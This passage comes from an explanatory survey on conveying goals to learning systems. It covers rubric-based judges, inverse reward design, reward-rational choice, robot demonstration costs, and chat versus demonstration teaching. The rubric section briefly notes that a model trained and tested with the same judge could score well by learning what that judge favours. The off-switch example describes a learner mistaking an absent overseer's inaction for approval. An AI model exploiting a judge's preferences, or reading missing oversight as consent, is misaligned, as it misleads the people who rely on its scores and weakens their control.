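| Judge without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge with a model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
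| Judge with a rubric by doctors | 34.8% |
| Judge with a model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The rubrics did much better than behaviour cloning. However, a rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer hardly beat showing the judge the reference, so a good part of the benefit came from expert knowledge in the answers and not from the checklist format. The test also favours rubrics because it scores answers with the same kind of criteria. GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and testing, so a model that had learned what this particular judge scores highly would also do well.

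### Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec

The companies that developed these methods now publish long documents about how their models should behave. Anthropic released a new constitution for its Claude models on 21 January 2026. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that it relies more on reasoning from principles than on rigid rules, but keeps some absolute prohibitions, such as on helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic uses the text to create synthetic training data and to rank possible responses, as it did with its constitution in 2022. It has also tried a more direct method, training models on documents about the constitution, which Kutasov and colleagues describe in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* applies to the main Claude models for general use, and the company has specialised models that do not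 fully fit it.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Deliberative alignment is the clearest published example of the company training on such text. OpenAI puts written policies in the prompts of the model that generates examples and the judge that scores answers, and trains the final model on reasoning that refers to those policies. That work dealt with safety policies, which are only part of what the Model Spec covers.

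Later in 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that the company removed much of the detailed guidance on style because more capable models need judgement in cases the instructions don't cover. A model trained on the new version must decide more for itself, much as a model told only to keep an animal fed must decide whether to give it water. OpenAI is now looking for training methods that teach models the reasons behind the principles, which could help them fill such gaps as the company would have wanted.

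## The case for combining them

A designer can write a reward function, demonstrate the task and describe it in a sentence, and the three may disagree. Some researchers treat all three as evidence about a goal in the designer's head, which the learner can never observe, instead of choosing one to follow. They think the learner should work out which goals fit the evidence so far, and act cautiously or ask the designer where those goals conflict.

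Inverse reinforcement learning already treats demonstrations as evidence of the intended goal. Treating a written reward as evidence is less intuitive, because a written reward looks like the goal itself.

### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target quickly. Alice expects lawns and dirt paths, so she rewards reaching the target and makes grass a little worse than dirt. She never thinks of lava and sets no penalty for it, so a robot that encounters lava and takes her reward literally may drive straight into it. A robot that knows which terrain she had in mind has no reason to treat the missing penalty as evidence that she considers lava safe, because a penalty would have changed nothing on that terrain.

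Inverse reward design turns this reasoning into a calculation. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they are thinking of. Write $\tilde w$ for the weights the designer wrote and $w$ for the weights she may really want. Let $\mu(\tilde w)$ be the feature totals that a learner trained on $\tilde w$ collects, on average, in the designer's environment. The probability that someone who wants $w$ writes $\tilde w$ is

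$$P(\tilde w \mid w) = \frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot\mu(\tilde w)}}{\sum_{w'} e^{\beta\, w\cdot\mu(w')}}$$

The sum covers every reward she could have written, and $\beta$ measures her skill. At $\beta = 0$ she writes rewards at random, and at a high $\beta$ she nearly always writes one of the best. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible goal:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto P(\tilde w \mid w)\,P(w)$$

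where $P(w)$ is how plausible the goal was before she wrote anything.

In Hungry Thirsty, the features are the numbers of steps spent in each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and the weights are the four numbers in the list. Suppose the designer writes [−1, 0.5, 1, 1] with a layout in mind where food and water are three moves apart. By the simplified sums used earlier, going back and forth is the best policy in that layout under both this list and the success measure, [0, 0, 1, 1]. The formula depends on the written list only through the behaviour it produces, so the learner ends up with the same beliefs whichever of the two lists she wrote. It must therefore allow both that she values freedom from thirst for its own sake, as the 0.5 suggests, and that she added the 0.5 as a hint.

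The exact calculation is difficult because it requires solving a planning problem for every reward the designer might have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest a shortcut. The robot works out what the written reward would make it do in the designer's environment, treats that behaviour as if it had been demonstrated $\beta$ times, and runs maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on those demonstrations. The written reward then provides about as much information as a few demonstrations in one place. This is a disadvantage when the designer gets the reward right, because the learner is as uncertain about a correct list as about a flawed one, even though following the correct list literally would have worked in every layout.

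### Acting cautiously

Uncertainty about the goal helps only if it changes what the learner does. A learner that maximises its average return over all the candidate goals behaves as if it were certain of the average goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead choose the behaviour whose lowest return across the candidates is highest. The table applies this rule to the returns calculated earlier for food and water in opposite corners, six moves apart.

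| Behaviour over 23 steps | Return if she wants [0, 0, 1, 1] | Return if she wants [−1, 0.5, 1, 1] | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round trip | 10 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Drinking throughout | 0 | 11.5 | 0 |

If a learner takes the written list literally, it drinks, because 11.5 is more than 7.5. The cautious learner makes the round trip, as the designer wanted.

However, the rule depends on an unstated choice of zero, because it compares returns under reward functions that have no common zero. Suppose the engineers measure everything relative to staying at the water. Drinking then scores 0 under both lists, while the round trip scores 10 under one and −4 under the other. The round trip's worst case is now −4, so the cautious learner stays and drinks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that the choice of zero made a substantial difference in their tests. The best choice was to measure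 returns relative to typical behaviour in the designer's environment, which also favours the round trip in the grid.

The experiments used simulated terrain, with training maps that were 70% dirt and 30% grass and test maps that included 5% lava. In the harder versions, the robot had 50 sensor readings for each square and no lava detector. The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one. The problem became much harder for both robots when the reward depended on a program that sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, which could easily misclassify lava as the target. Caution also has a drawback that the experiments did not measure, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold.

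No people wrote rewards in these tests, but the experts studied by Booth and colleagues give some idea of how well the central assumption fits real designers. At least 11 of the 30 submitted a reward that was right when food and water were in adjacent corners but wrong when they were in opposite corners. Inverse reward design assumes this pattern, and Booth and colleagues count the result as support for the method. However, five experts submitted rewards that were wrong even in the easy layout, and a learner that trusted those would treat a mistake as an example of good behaviour. The experts also tended to make the same mistake, forgetting that rewards add up, whereas the formula allows only for random errors.

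### Every input as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend this idea to almost anything a person might do around a robot. They treat each input as a choice from a set of options, and assume that the person tends to choose options that stand for good behaviour. If $C$ is the set of options, $c$ the one chosen and $r$ the reward function the person has in mind, then

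$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, R(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, R(c')}}$$

Here $R(c)$ is the average return, under $r$, of the behaviour that option $c$ stands for. To use the formula, an engineer has to supply the set of options and a rule that links each option to behaviour.

| Input | Options the person chose from | Behaviour the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Preference comparison | The two clips on the screen | The clip itself |
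| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have recorded | The trajectory itself |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Written reward | Every reward the designer could have written | What a learner trained on it does in the designer's environment |
| Instruction in words | Every instruction that would make sense for the task | Any behaviour that fits the instruction, all equally likely |
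| Off switch | Pressing it or doing nothing | Stopping on the spot, or carrying on as planned |
| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | What the robot did, or what the person had expected it to do |
| State of a room | Every state the room could be in | Whatever people must have done to leave it that way |

Several earlier methods use the same formula with different sets of options to choose from. The formula gives the Bradley–Terry model when the options are two clips, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning when they are all possible trajectories, and inverse reward design when they are all possible written rewards.

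The options a person passed over also carry information. A robot told not to go into the water could obey by never moving. But someone who wanted it to stay still would have said so, and the formula accounts for this because "stay still" is also in the set of instructions the person could have chosen. Jeon and colleagues point out that linguists and psychologists already model conversation this way.

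### Adding up the evidence

If a person's inputs are independent of one another once her goal is fixed, the learner can simply multiply their probabilities:

$$P(c_1, \dots, c_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid r, C_i)$$

Suppose the designer has written [−1, 0.5, 1, 1] for the near layout, and the learner considers that list and the success measure equally likely to be her goal. It then shows her two clips from the far layout, a round trip and 23 steps of drinking, and she picks the round trip. With $\beta = 1$, the success measure gives this choice a probability of almost 100%, because it scores the round trip 10 points higher than the drinking. The flawed list gives the choice a probability of 1.8%, because it scores the round trip 4 points lower. One answer therefore raises the probability of the success measure from 50% to 98%.

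The same question about the near layout would have been almost useless, because the round trip also scores higher there under the flawed list, by half a point. Her answer would have raised the probability only to 62%. A learner can do this calculation in advance and ask the question it expects to learn most from. When Jeon and colleagues let a simulated robot choose between types of input, demonstrations were best at first, when it knew little about the reward, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning.

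A person can narrate a demonstration, combining two inputs. For example, the person who demonstrates the near layout might add that drinking matters only because it lets the animal eat. Under the formula, her words favour the success measure because someone who wanted the flawed list could have chosen a better sentence, such as "Never let it get thirsty". Her demonstration shows things she left unsaid, for instance that the learner should keep eating until it is thirsty rather than leave after one bite. Other inputs can also be combined, as in EARS, a system that uses a description together with preference comparisons.

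### Choices that nobody made

Jeon and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their method. In a comparison, the options are shown on the screen, but for most other kinds of input the engineer has to guess which options the person was choosing from. If the guess is wrong, the learner may infer a worse reward function.

A learner can easily misread an unused off switch. Suppose the grid learner is drinking at the water and nobody presses the button. If the person wants the success measure, the learner earns nothing whether it is on or off, so the formula gives a 50% chance that she leaves it running. If she wants the flawed list, switching the learner off would soon leave it thirsty and losing a point on every step, so she would almost certainly leave it running. Each stretch of 23 steps without an intervention therefore doubles the odds in favour of the flawed list. Six such stretches, which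 fit easily into one episode, outweigh the informative comparison above. But if she was out of the room, she had no choice to make, and the learner has mistaken her absence for approval.

Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

### Finding the gaps in a demonstration

Two recent systems apply the idea to robots that first learn from demonstrations and then use language to find out what the demonstrations left unclear. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes the first. In its example, a person repeatedly guides a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee across a table. She always keeps the mug upright but passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The varying distance could mean either that she doesn't care how close the mug gets to the laptop, or that she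 cares but had too much else to think about.

Her movements cannot settle which, and the reason is visible in the model. It gives every feature its own level of attention:

$$P(\tau \mid w, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, w_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

For feature $i$, $\phi_i(\tau)$ is its total over the trajectory $\tau$, $w_i$ is how much the person cares about it, and $\beta_i$ is how closely she attended to it. Only the product $\beta_i w_i$ affects what she does, so a feature she ignored looks the same as one that doesn't matter to her.

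The system deals with this in five steps:

1. A language model removes features that are probably irrelevant, such as the distance to an apple.
2. The system measures how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations.
3. It compares this with simulated demonstrators who did or did not attend to the feature. High variation suggests a gap.
4. The robot names the gap in a fixed sentence, for example that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations.
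5. It combines the two sets, relying on the new demonstrations for the feature it named and on the old ones for the rest.

Twelve people tried this with a real arm, each giving extra demonstrations under three conditions: without guidance, after watching the robot perform the task as it had learned it so far, and after hearing the sentence. A score measured how well the learned reward picked out good trajectories, on a scale where 1 is the full range from worst to best. The extra demonstrations raised this score by 0.021 after people heard the sentence, but lowered it by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after they watched the robot.

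These effects are small, and the sentence may not have improved the demonstrations at all. The condition with the sentence was the only one in which the program had information about which feature people had attended to and weighted the demonstrations accordingly. When Merker and colleagues applied the weights in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. When they removed the weights from the condition with the sentence, the same demonstrations lowered the score by 0.017. Whether the demonstrations helped or harmed therefore depended on how the program modeled the person who gave them.

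Participants mostly said that they had concentrated on the feature the sentence named, whereas after watching the robot they often misjudged what it had failed to learn. But the sentence did not significantly reduce their workload, and only five of the twelve preferred it, the same number as preferred watching the robot. The researchers ensured that the sentence always named the right feature, so the study did not test what happens when the robot's diagnosis is wrong.

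### Questions instead of more demonstrations

The first system asks for more help from someone who has already struggled to show everything at once. The second system, from *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), has the robot ask her to compare two trajectories instead. The robot uses its diagnosis of the gaps in two ways.

The first use is to correct the robot's starting beliefs, or *prior*. The robot keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about well-covered features, discards what it inferred about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then picks the comparison it expects to learn the most from, usually a pair that differs on a neglected feature. The second use is to explain to the person which feature to focus on. The robot assumes that she does so, and ignores the other features when it interprets her answer.

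In simulation, the corrected prior scored an average of 13% higher than the standard method after five questions and 11% higher after ten. When one feature was missing, explanations raised the score over the first few questions, but it then fell. Answers about the laptop alone don't show how much the laptop matters relative to spilling the coffee, and as the weight on the laptop grew, the weights on everything else shrank. If the robot mistook a well-taught feature for a gap, it also discarded good information and needed several answers to recover it.

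The user study had 12 participants and a two-by-two design. Each person went through all four combinations of a standard or corrected prior, with or without an explanation, and answered ten questions for each of two tasks. In one task the laptop was the neglected feature, and in the other it was a person nearby. Both changes improved the learned reward:

| Effect on the learned reward | F(1, 11) | p | Partial eta squared |
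|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected prior | 126.68 | < 0.001 | 0.92 |
| Explanation | 71.92 | < 0.001 | 0.87 |
| Extra gain from using both | 15.33 | 0.002 | 0.58 |

Partial eta squared is the share of the variation that an effect accounts for once the other effects are set aside, so these effects are large and consistent. The conditions were favourable, though, because the researchers gave the program the correct list of gaps. They also chose the true reward, told participants the four objectives and showed them good examples, so the study measured how well people can pass on a goal they have been given.

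Explanations made the questions easier to answer and reduced workload. But they did not make participants feel better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and rankings of the four versions showed no significant preference. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, which is the same information that was missing in the simulations.

Merker and colleagues also compared workload between people who answered questions with explanations and a separate group of 12, from the earlier work, who had given physical demonstrations after similar explanations. On a standard questionnaire, physical demand averaged 3.8 for questions and 31.7 for demonstrations. Overall workload was 17.4 for questions and 24.2 for demonstrations, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without physical demand, the scores were closer, at 20.1 and 22.7. Clicking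 on one of two videos is less tiring than moving a robot arm, but there is no clear evidence that it takes less thought.

### Can the learner do without a model of the person?

The main objection to combining inputs is that each one needs its own model of how people produce it, and each added model could be wrong. More data may not correct the error. In the example of the woman whose phone kept ringing, every lapse added evidence for the wrong goal because the model did not account for the ringing.

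Multiplying the probabilities can make this worse because it assumes that a person's errors in one input are unrelated to her errors in another. A designer who forgets the long walk when she writes the reward will probably forget it when she chooses a layout for her demonstration. The learner then counts one oversight as two independent pieces of evidence.

Supporters can reply that using a single input also requires assumptions about the person who provides it. Following a written reward literally assumes that its author foresaw every environment in which the learner would act. Many of the experts in the grid study had not allowed even for a longer walk between food and water. Behaviour cloning assumes that whatever the demonstrator did was worth copying. Engineers can at least inspect an explicit model with a skill parameter and replace it when they find a better one.

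The reply is strongest when the inputs fail in different ways. A person who overlooks the far layout when writing the reward may still recognise a starving learner on video, as in the deciding comparison above. To catch such a mistake, the learner hardly needs a theory of how people write rewards. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of Muslimani and colleagues works without one. It measures how often a written reward and a person's rankings agree, and the designer resolves any conflict. Nine of the 11 practitioners who tried it preferred having it to seeing the reward functions alone. But a learner can't work out from this measure alone what to do in an unfamiliar place when no designer is watching.

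The two robot systems support a limited case for combining inputs. When the features a person neglected are known, a few well-chosen questions can correct the weights. But in both studies the researchers had listed the features in advance, and everyone already knew that the laptop mattered. Alice's list, by contrast, did not include lava, so a robot that chooses its questions from her list will never ask about it.

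## What each route costs

The person's time is only one of five costs, but it is usually the one people have in mind when they call language the cheapest route. Typing "open the drawer" takes a few seconds, while recording a hundred demonstrations takes hours and tuning a reward function can take days.

| Cost | Written reward | Demonstrations | Description in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's time | Rounds of revision | Grows with every recording | A few sentences, plus preparing the task for the model |
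| Skill | Programming and reinforcement learning | Doing the task or steering a machine through it | Ordinary writing, plus some programming |
| Equipment | A simulator or robot to train in | A robot, or a camera worn by a person | A simulator or robot to train in |
| Computing | One training run per revision | Often a single supervised run | Calls to a language model, and many runs if it searches over reward code |
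| Checking | Reading the formula, testing the policy | Discarding bad recordings, testing the policy | Reading the code or sampling the judge's scores, testing the policy |

Demonstrations have the best-documented prices, because companies now buy and sell them by the hour.

### An hour of robot data

The traditional way to record a robot demonstration is *teleoperation*, in which a person moves the robot with controls while a computer records data from its cameras and joints. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, considers expense its biggest drawback, since every recording occupies both a robot and a person. Operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, so the movements are clumsy, and as Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

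*What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* (2026), from the newsletter Inside China's Machine, estimates the cost of robot demonstrations from company filings and press reports. Chinese data factories employ at least one operator per robot and pay 21 to 26 yuan an hour (roughly $3 to $4). At AgiBot, a robot maker in Shanghai, a reporter watched one station produce about 200 recordings in a day. The average recording in AgiBot's public dataset lasts 10.7 seconds, so a shift yields about 36 minutes of data. Each eleven-second demonstration therefore takes two to three minutes of paid time, much of it spent rearranging objects and redoing failed attempts.

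AgiBot's total output suggests a far lower rate. Its facility made about a million recordings in nine months, which is under seven minutes of data per robot per day, assuming 100 robots.

| Per usable hour of data | At the busy station's rate | At the whole facility's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's time | 13–16 hours | 68–86 hours |
| Labour | 265–416 yuan | 1,431–2,244 yuan |
| Wear on the robot | 473 yuan | 2,555 yuan |
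| Total, with a little computing | 740–890 yuan | 3,990–4,800 yuan |

The robot's share of the cost assumes a price of 308,100 yuan and a life of three years. The second column is less certain than the first, because AgiBot may have collected more data than it had announced. The totals leave out premises, annotation and inspection, but even without these costs there is hardly any profit at the busy station's rate, because such data sells for only 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour.

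### Recording people instead of robots

Recording demonstrations with a head-mounted camera avoids the cost of a robot. The Standard's *China's embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data* reports pay of around 20 yuan an hour, or 200 yuan a day, for people who wear sensors while doing tasks in factories, shops and homes. Scroll.in describes a woman in her fifties who films her own chores for six hours a day at the same hourly rate. Recording people who are already at work can be cheaper still. Yi (易, 2026), in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* ("Ten yuan an hour: she sold herself to robots"), describes a clothing factory where machinists earn an extra 10 yuan an hour for wearing head cameras while they sew as usual, so the recording needs no separate shift.

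Generalist AI, an American robotics company, had collected 270,000 hours of such data by November 2025 and was adding more than 10,000 hours a week, according to its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. Its next model, GEN-1, was trained on half a million hours. According to The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026), the data came from cheap devices worn by people, and the model's general training used no robot data. The company also prefers these recordings for their quality, because people move faster and more fluently with their own hands than through a robot's controls.

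| Collection | Hours | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot World | 2,976 | Teleoperated robots |
| EgoScale | 20,854 | People, with head-mounted cameras |
| Training data for GEN-0 | 270,000 | People handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces |
| Nvidia's first-person data for GR00T 2 | over 400,000 | People, on video |
| Training data for GEN-1 | 500,000 | People wearing recording devices |
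| JD.com's target for 2028 | 10 million | People, on video |

Data totals for the whole field depend on what one counts. Gasgoo's *Embodied Intelligence Data, How Long Until Supply Is Sufficient?* (2026) estimates that the world had 500,000 hours of high-quality interaction data in early 2026. GEN-1 alone used that much, so this figure must exclude a lot of the footage in the table.

### Turning footage into training data

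Behaviour cloning needs the action at every step, and a video of someone folding a shirt doesn't contain the robot's actions. For EgoScale, researchers first had to estimate how the camera and hands had moved. They then trained the system on matched demonstrations, in which people and robots did the same tasks, and finally on the robot's own tasks. Its success rate was 54% higher than that of a system without the earlier training, but this gain reflects the whole sequence, not just the video. Yi also notes that video reveals little about force and touch, and that human and robot bodies differ.

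Preparing footage can cost more than filming it. An unnamed industry expert estimated to the newsletter ChinaTalk that an hour of footage costs 500 to 700 yuan to prepare, against about 100 yuan to capture. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* repeated these figures in October 2026. A data supplier interviewed in Yicai Global's *Embodied AI Adopts New Training Data Model* also described processing as a burden, saying that human recordings take far more labour to process than robot data.

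If the expert is right, an hour of footage costs 600 to 800 yuan by the time a robot can learn from it. That is close to the 740 to 890 yuan for teleoperation at a busy station, though far below the cost of teleoperation at the whole facility's rate. But Yi reports that data collected without a robot sells for 100 to 300 yuan an hour, which is less than the expert's estimate of the cost of preparing it. The two figures probably refer to different products. ChinaTalk was describing footage made to order, for which the buyer may specify the lighting, background and movements, and the cheaper data may have had much less processing.

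How much a robot learns from each hour of data also matters. Adding the first-person data raised GR00T 2's average progress through 72 tasks from 50% to 70%. But Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University quoted by Scroll.in, considers it "very unproven" that video and teleoperation will produce robots that can work anywhere.

### By hand, joystick, headset or gesture

For a single task, a person can also take hold of the robot's arm and guide it, which roboticists call kinesthetic teaching. Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, compared this with a joystick and with hand gestures that a sensor tracks. Eight people taught an arm three tasks, and the robot replayed each of the 168 recordings, usually at least three times. Dividing the average length of a recording by the share of replays that succeeded gives a rough time per success:

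| Task | Guiding by hand | Joystick | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a peg in a bowl | 20 s | 26 s | 41 s |
| Touch a point with a probe | 23 s | 49 s | 58 s |
| Wrap a cable | 41 s | 123 s | 153 s |

The joystick was the most reliable method for the peg task, with 99% of replays succeeding compared with 88% for guiding by hand, but it took longer. These figures measure only how often the robot could repeat a recording, so they don't show how well it could learn from one.

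In *How to Train Your Robots?*, Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) trained policies on demonstrations given in three ways. One person gave 100 demonstrations of each of three tasks by guiding the robot's arm by hand, using a virtual-reality controller, and using a spacemouse, a small one-handed controller. Guiding by hand produced the best policies for opening a drawer and turning a glass over, but it did worse for pressing a soap-style pump because the recorded arm positions don't show how hard the person pushed.

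Guiding by hand also involves extra work that is easy to overlook. The robot has to replay each movement so that the program can record the commands that produce it, and the pump needed two replays. Twelve students learned this method fastest and found it the least mentally demanding, yet most would have chosen remote control for collecting a large dataset because it is less tiring. (Merker and colleagues found a similar gap in physical effort between demonstrating and answering questions.) Li and colleagues therefore suggest mixing a few demonstrations by hand with more from virtual reality, which raised success by 20% on average. The evidence is thin, though. For the glass, the mixture succeeded 75% of the time and demonstrations by hand alone 70%, a difference of one attempt in 20.

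### Revising a written reward

A written reward mainly requires an engineer's attention, most of it for revision, and needs no recordings or language model calls. In a study by Muslimani, Du and colleagues, practitioners tuning a simulated spacecraft's reward changed the weights 44 to 50 times on average. At ten minutes a change, 48 changes take a working day. Waiting for training can take much longer, because the engineer has to see each result before trying the next idea. Forty-eight training runs take two days at an hour each, or nearly seven weeks at a day each.

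The skill is expensive and doesn't guarantee a good result. More than half of the experts in the Hungry Thirsty study submitted a faulty reward. A budget that covers only the work up to the first seemingly successful reward leaves out the cost of finding such mistakes. Checks like the parked-car test are cheap compared with one wasted training run.

Written rewards require the least money and work for mathematics and programming problems. Once someone has supplied the answers or the tests, a computer can check a million attempts for almost nothing, and nobody has to adjust any reward weights.

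### Paying a judge

Each call to a language-model judge costs little, but the calls add up during training. If a learner trains for 10,000 episodes and the judge reads each one once, as in the experiments of Kwon and colleagues, that requires 10,000 calls. Scoring all 100 steps of each episode separately would require a million. Judging also takes time. At the speeds reported for *Reward-Zero*, comparing a million images with a sentence takes about 83 minutes, whereas having a model describe them first takes 23 days, unless many copies run in parallel.

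In *RLAIF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues replaced human preference comparisons with a model's and estimated the price of each. Having GPT-4 compare two summaries, once in each order to cancel any bias towards the first, cost about 6 cents. A human label from Google's annotation service cost about 67 cents.

That estimate is out of date, but its arithmetic is easy to redo. Each call read about 830 tokens (the fragments of text that companies charge for) and wrote 61. If a model now costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, the two calls cost about half a cent. If the model first writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning each time, they cost 2.5 cents. A person who earns $20 an hour and takes two minutes still costs 67 cents, and a doctor who earns $150 an hour and takes five minutes costs $12.50. On these assumptions, the model is between 27 and 2,500 times cheaper per label,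 depending on who would otherwise do the work and whether the model writes out its reasoning.

When training a language model, having an expert check the judge's scores can cost far more than running the judge. Gunjal and colleagues had rubrics for about 40,000 questions. If a learner writes 16 answers to each and the judge reads every answer once, a single pass takes 640,000 calls, or about $3,200 at half a cent each. Checking ten criteria in separate calls would raise that to $32,000. If a doctor then reviews 1% of the judge's scores, at five minutes each, the review takes 533 hours and costs $80,000. A team can save most of that by reviewing fewer scores, but then it knows less about whether the judge is right.

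A team can make fewer calls to the judge by fitting a reward model to a limited set of the judge's choices, as Bai and colleagues did. The reward model then scores each answer at much lower cost.

With reward code, the main use of computation shifts from language model calls to training runs. One Eureka search takes up to 80 training runs, and the five searches for each task take up to 400, which an engineer would rarely attempt. But the computer can train the 16 candidates in each round at the same time, so a five-round search may take only as long as five consecutive training runs, while 48 revisions by hand take as long as 48.

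### One task by all three routes

Suppose a laboratory wants a robot arm to open a drawer, and already has the arm and a simulator of it. An engineer costs $60 an hour, an operator $20, the robot $10 and a graphics processor $2. A training run in simulation takes one hour. These prices are invented, and so are the hours except where they follow the figures above.

- For the written reward, the engineer spends two hours on code that measures distances to the handle and eight hours on 48 revisions.
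- For the demonstrations, the engineer spends four hours setting up cameras and software, and an operator records 100 demonstrations at three minutes each. Training a clone takes ten hours of computing.
- For the description, the engineer spends two hours describing the simulator to a language model, one hour writing a measure of success, and half an hour on the request. One search makes 80 training runs, and the calls that write the code cost $8.

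Every route ends with two hours of tests on the real arm. Reading the generated reward code takes another hour.

| | Written reward | Demonstrations | Description turned into reward code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's time | $600 | $240 | $210 |
| Operator's time | – | $100 | – |
| Robot time for recording | – | $50 | – |
| Computing | $96 | $20 | $168 |
| Checking | $140 | $140 | $200 |
| Total | $836 | $550 | $578 |

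Using a description instead of a written reward saves nearly $400 of engineering but adds about a third of that in computing and checking costs. It isn't cheaper than demonstrating, and small changes alter how the routes rank by total cost. If 24 revisions are enough, the written reward costs $548. If the learner can train directly on the measure of success, no revisions or search are needed, and the total is about $320.

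Whether the laboratory already has a simulator affects the costs most. If it doesn't, it would have to build one before using either reward, which at 40 hours of engineering adds $2,400 to the cost of each and nothing to the cost of demonstrations. Demonstrations become expensive when 100 are not enough. GEN-0's best results used more than 550 hours of recordings of the tasks themselves. At 13 to 16 operator-hours per usable hour, recording that much would take 7,000 to 9,000 hours of work.

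### The first task and the next one

Much of this spending does not recur. If the laboratory next wants the arm to open a cabinet, it can reuse the cameras, the description of the simulator and the code that measures distances. On the same assumptions, the second task costs about $310 by demonstration, $460 by description and $720 by written reward. The demonstrator still has to record the new task, and the search requires a new measure of success and another 80 runs.

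Starting from a large pretrained model can make a robot more reliable at later tasks without reducing the number of demonstrations each one needs. Generalist AI says that GEN-1 needs one hour of robot data for each new task. At 20 seconds per demonstration, that is about 180 demonstrations, more than the 100 in the budget above. According to The Robot Report, policies trained from scratch on a set of tasks succeeded 19% of the time, compared with 64% for those built on GEN-0 and 99% for those built on GEN-1. These are the company's own figures, for tasks it chose.

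At 600 to 800 yuan an hour, half a million hours of prepared footage would cost 300 to 400 million yuan, or about $45 million to $60 million. Generalist AI may have paid a very different amount. Spread over 100,000 tasks, that is $450 to $600 each, about as much as teaching the arm to open the drawer. A laboratory that only needs the arm to open a drawer could never justify the total, but a company that sells the model to thousands of customers might.

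Language models work the same way, which largely explains why the language route looks so cheap. The developer has already paid to train the model on a great deal of text about drawers, handles and negotiations, and recovers the money from all its users, so each user pays only for calls. Open datasets are free to use. Xiong recounts in *Data Hunger* that AgiBot released its recordings of 217 tasks, and Zhang (2026) reports in *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* on RoboMIND, a collection of more than 300,000 recordings of two-armed robots. Footage made to order is harder to share, because the buyer may insist on exclusive rights.

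Public money covers some of the cost of data collection in China. Data collection accounted for 45% of sales of the robot maker Leju's main humanoid in 2025, and the buyers named in Leju's filing were municipal development companies and a state research institute. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* argues that if these robots produce as little data as AgiBot's totals imply, the buyers bear the loss, while Leju has already been paid.

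The people who make the recordings also bear part of the cost of checking. *AoE* (Yang, 2026) describes a phone app that requires contributors to select and validate their own clips before uploading them. Mifeng, a data company that grew out of AgiBot, pays a base rate of 20 yuan per valid hour and removes footage that fails its checks. Yi reports that collectors may also pay 19 to 39 yuan a day to rent the recording device. At the base rate, a collector who rents the most expensive device and records two valid hours in a day earns 40 yuan and has 1 yuan left after paying the rental fee.

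## How well each route conveys what the person meant

A specification that takes little effort to write saves no work if the learner ends up with the wrong goal. It is hard to compare how accurately the routes convey a goal, because usually only the person knows what she meant. Researchers get around this by giving people a goal, asking them to communicate it to a learner, and measuring how much of it the learner understands. These experiments compare two routes at a time. In some of them the learner is another person, who is far better than most machines at guessing what people mean.

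### Teaching a rule by chat or by demonstration

In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) paired strangers online and gave one of each pair, the teacher, a rule to pass on to the other, the learner. The learner had eight seconds to steer a figure around a screen with five objects in each corner and collect the good ones. The objects were blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, and each of the eight kinds was worth +1 or −1. Only the teacher could see the values. After each round, some teachers typed messages to the learner, while others played the same screen themselves as the learner watched. After ten rounds, the learner had to give the value of each kind.

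The rules came in three levels of difficulty. The easiest depended on one feature, so blue objects might be good and pink ones bad. The intermediate rules combined two, so solid pink shapes and hollow blue ones might be good and the rest bad. The hardest used all three features.

In the 208 pairs that finished, learners taught by chat did better than those taught by demonstration, and the gap was larger for harder rules. Sumers and colleagues' regression implies that chat multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.2 for the easiest rules, 2.3 for the intermediate rules and 3.6 for the hardest. If a learner taught by demonstration had a 50% chance of being right, a learner taught by chat would have had a chance of about 54%, 70% or 78%, respectively.

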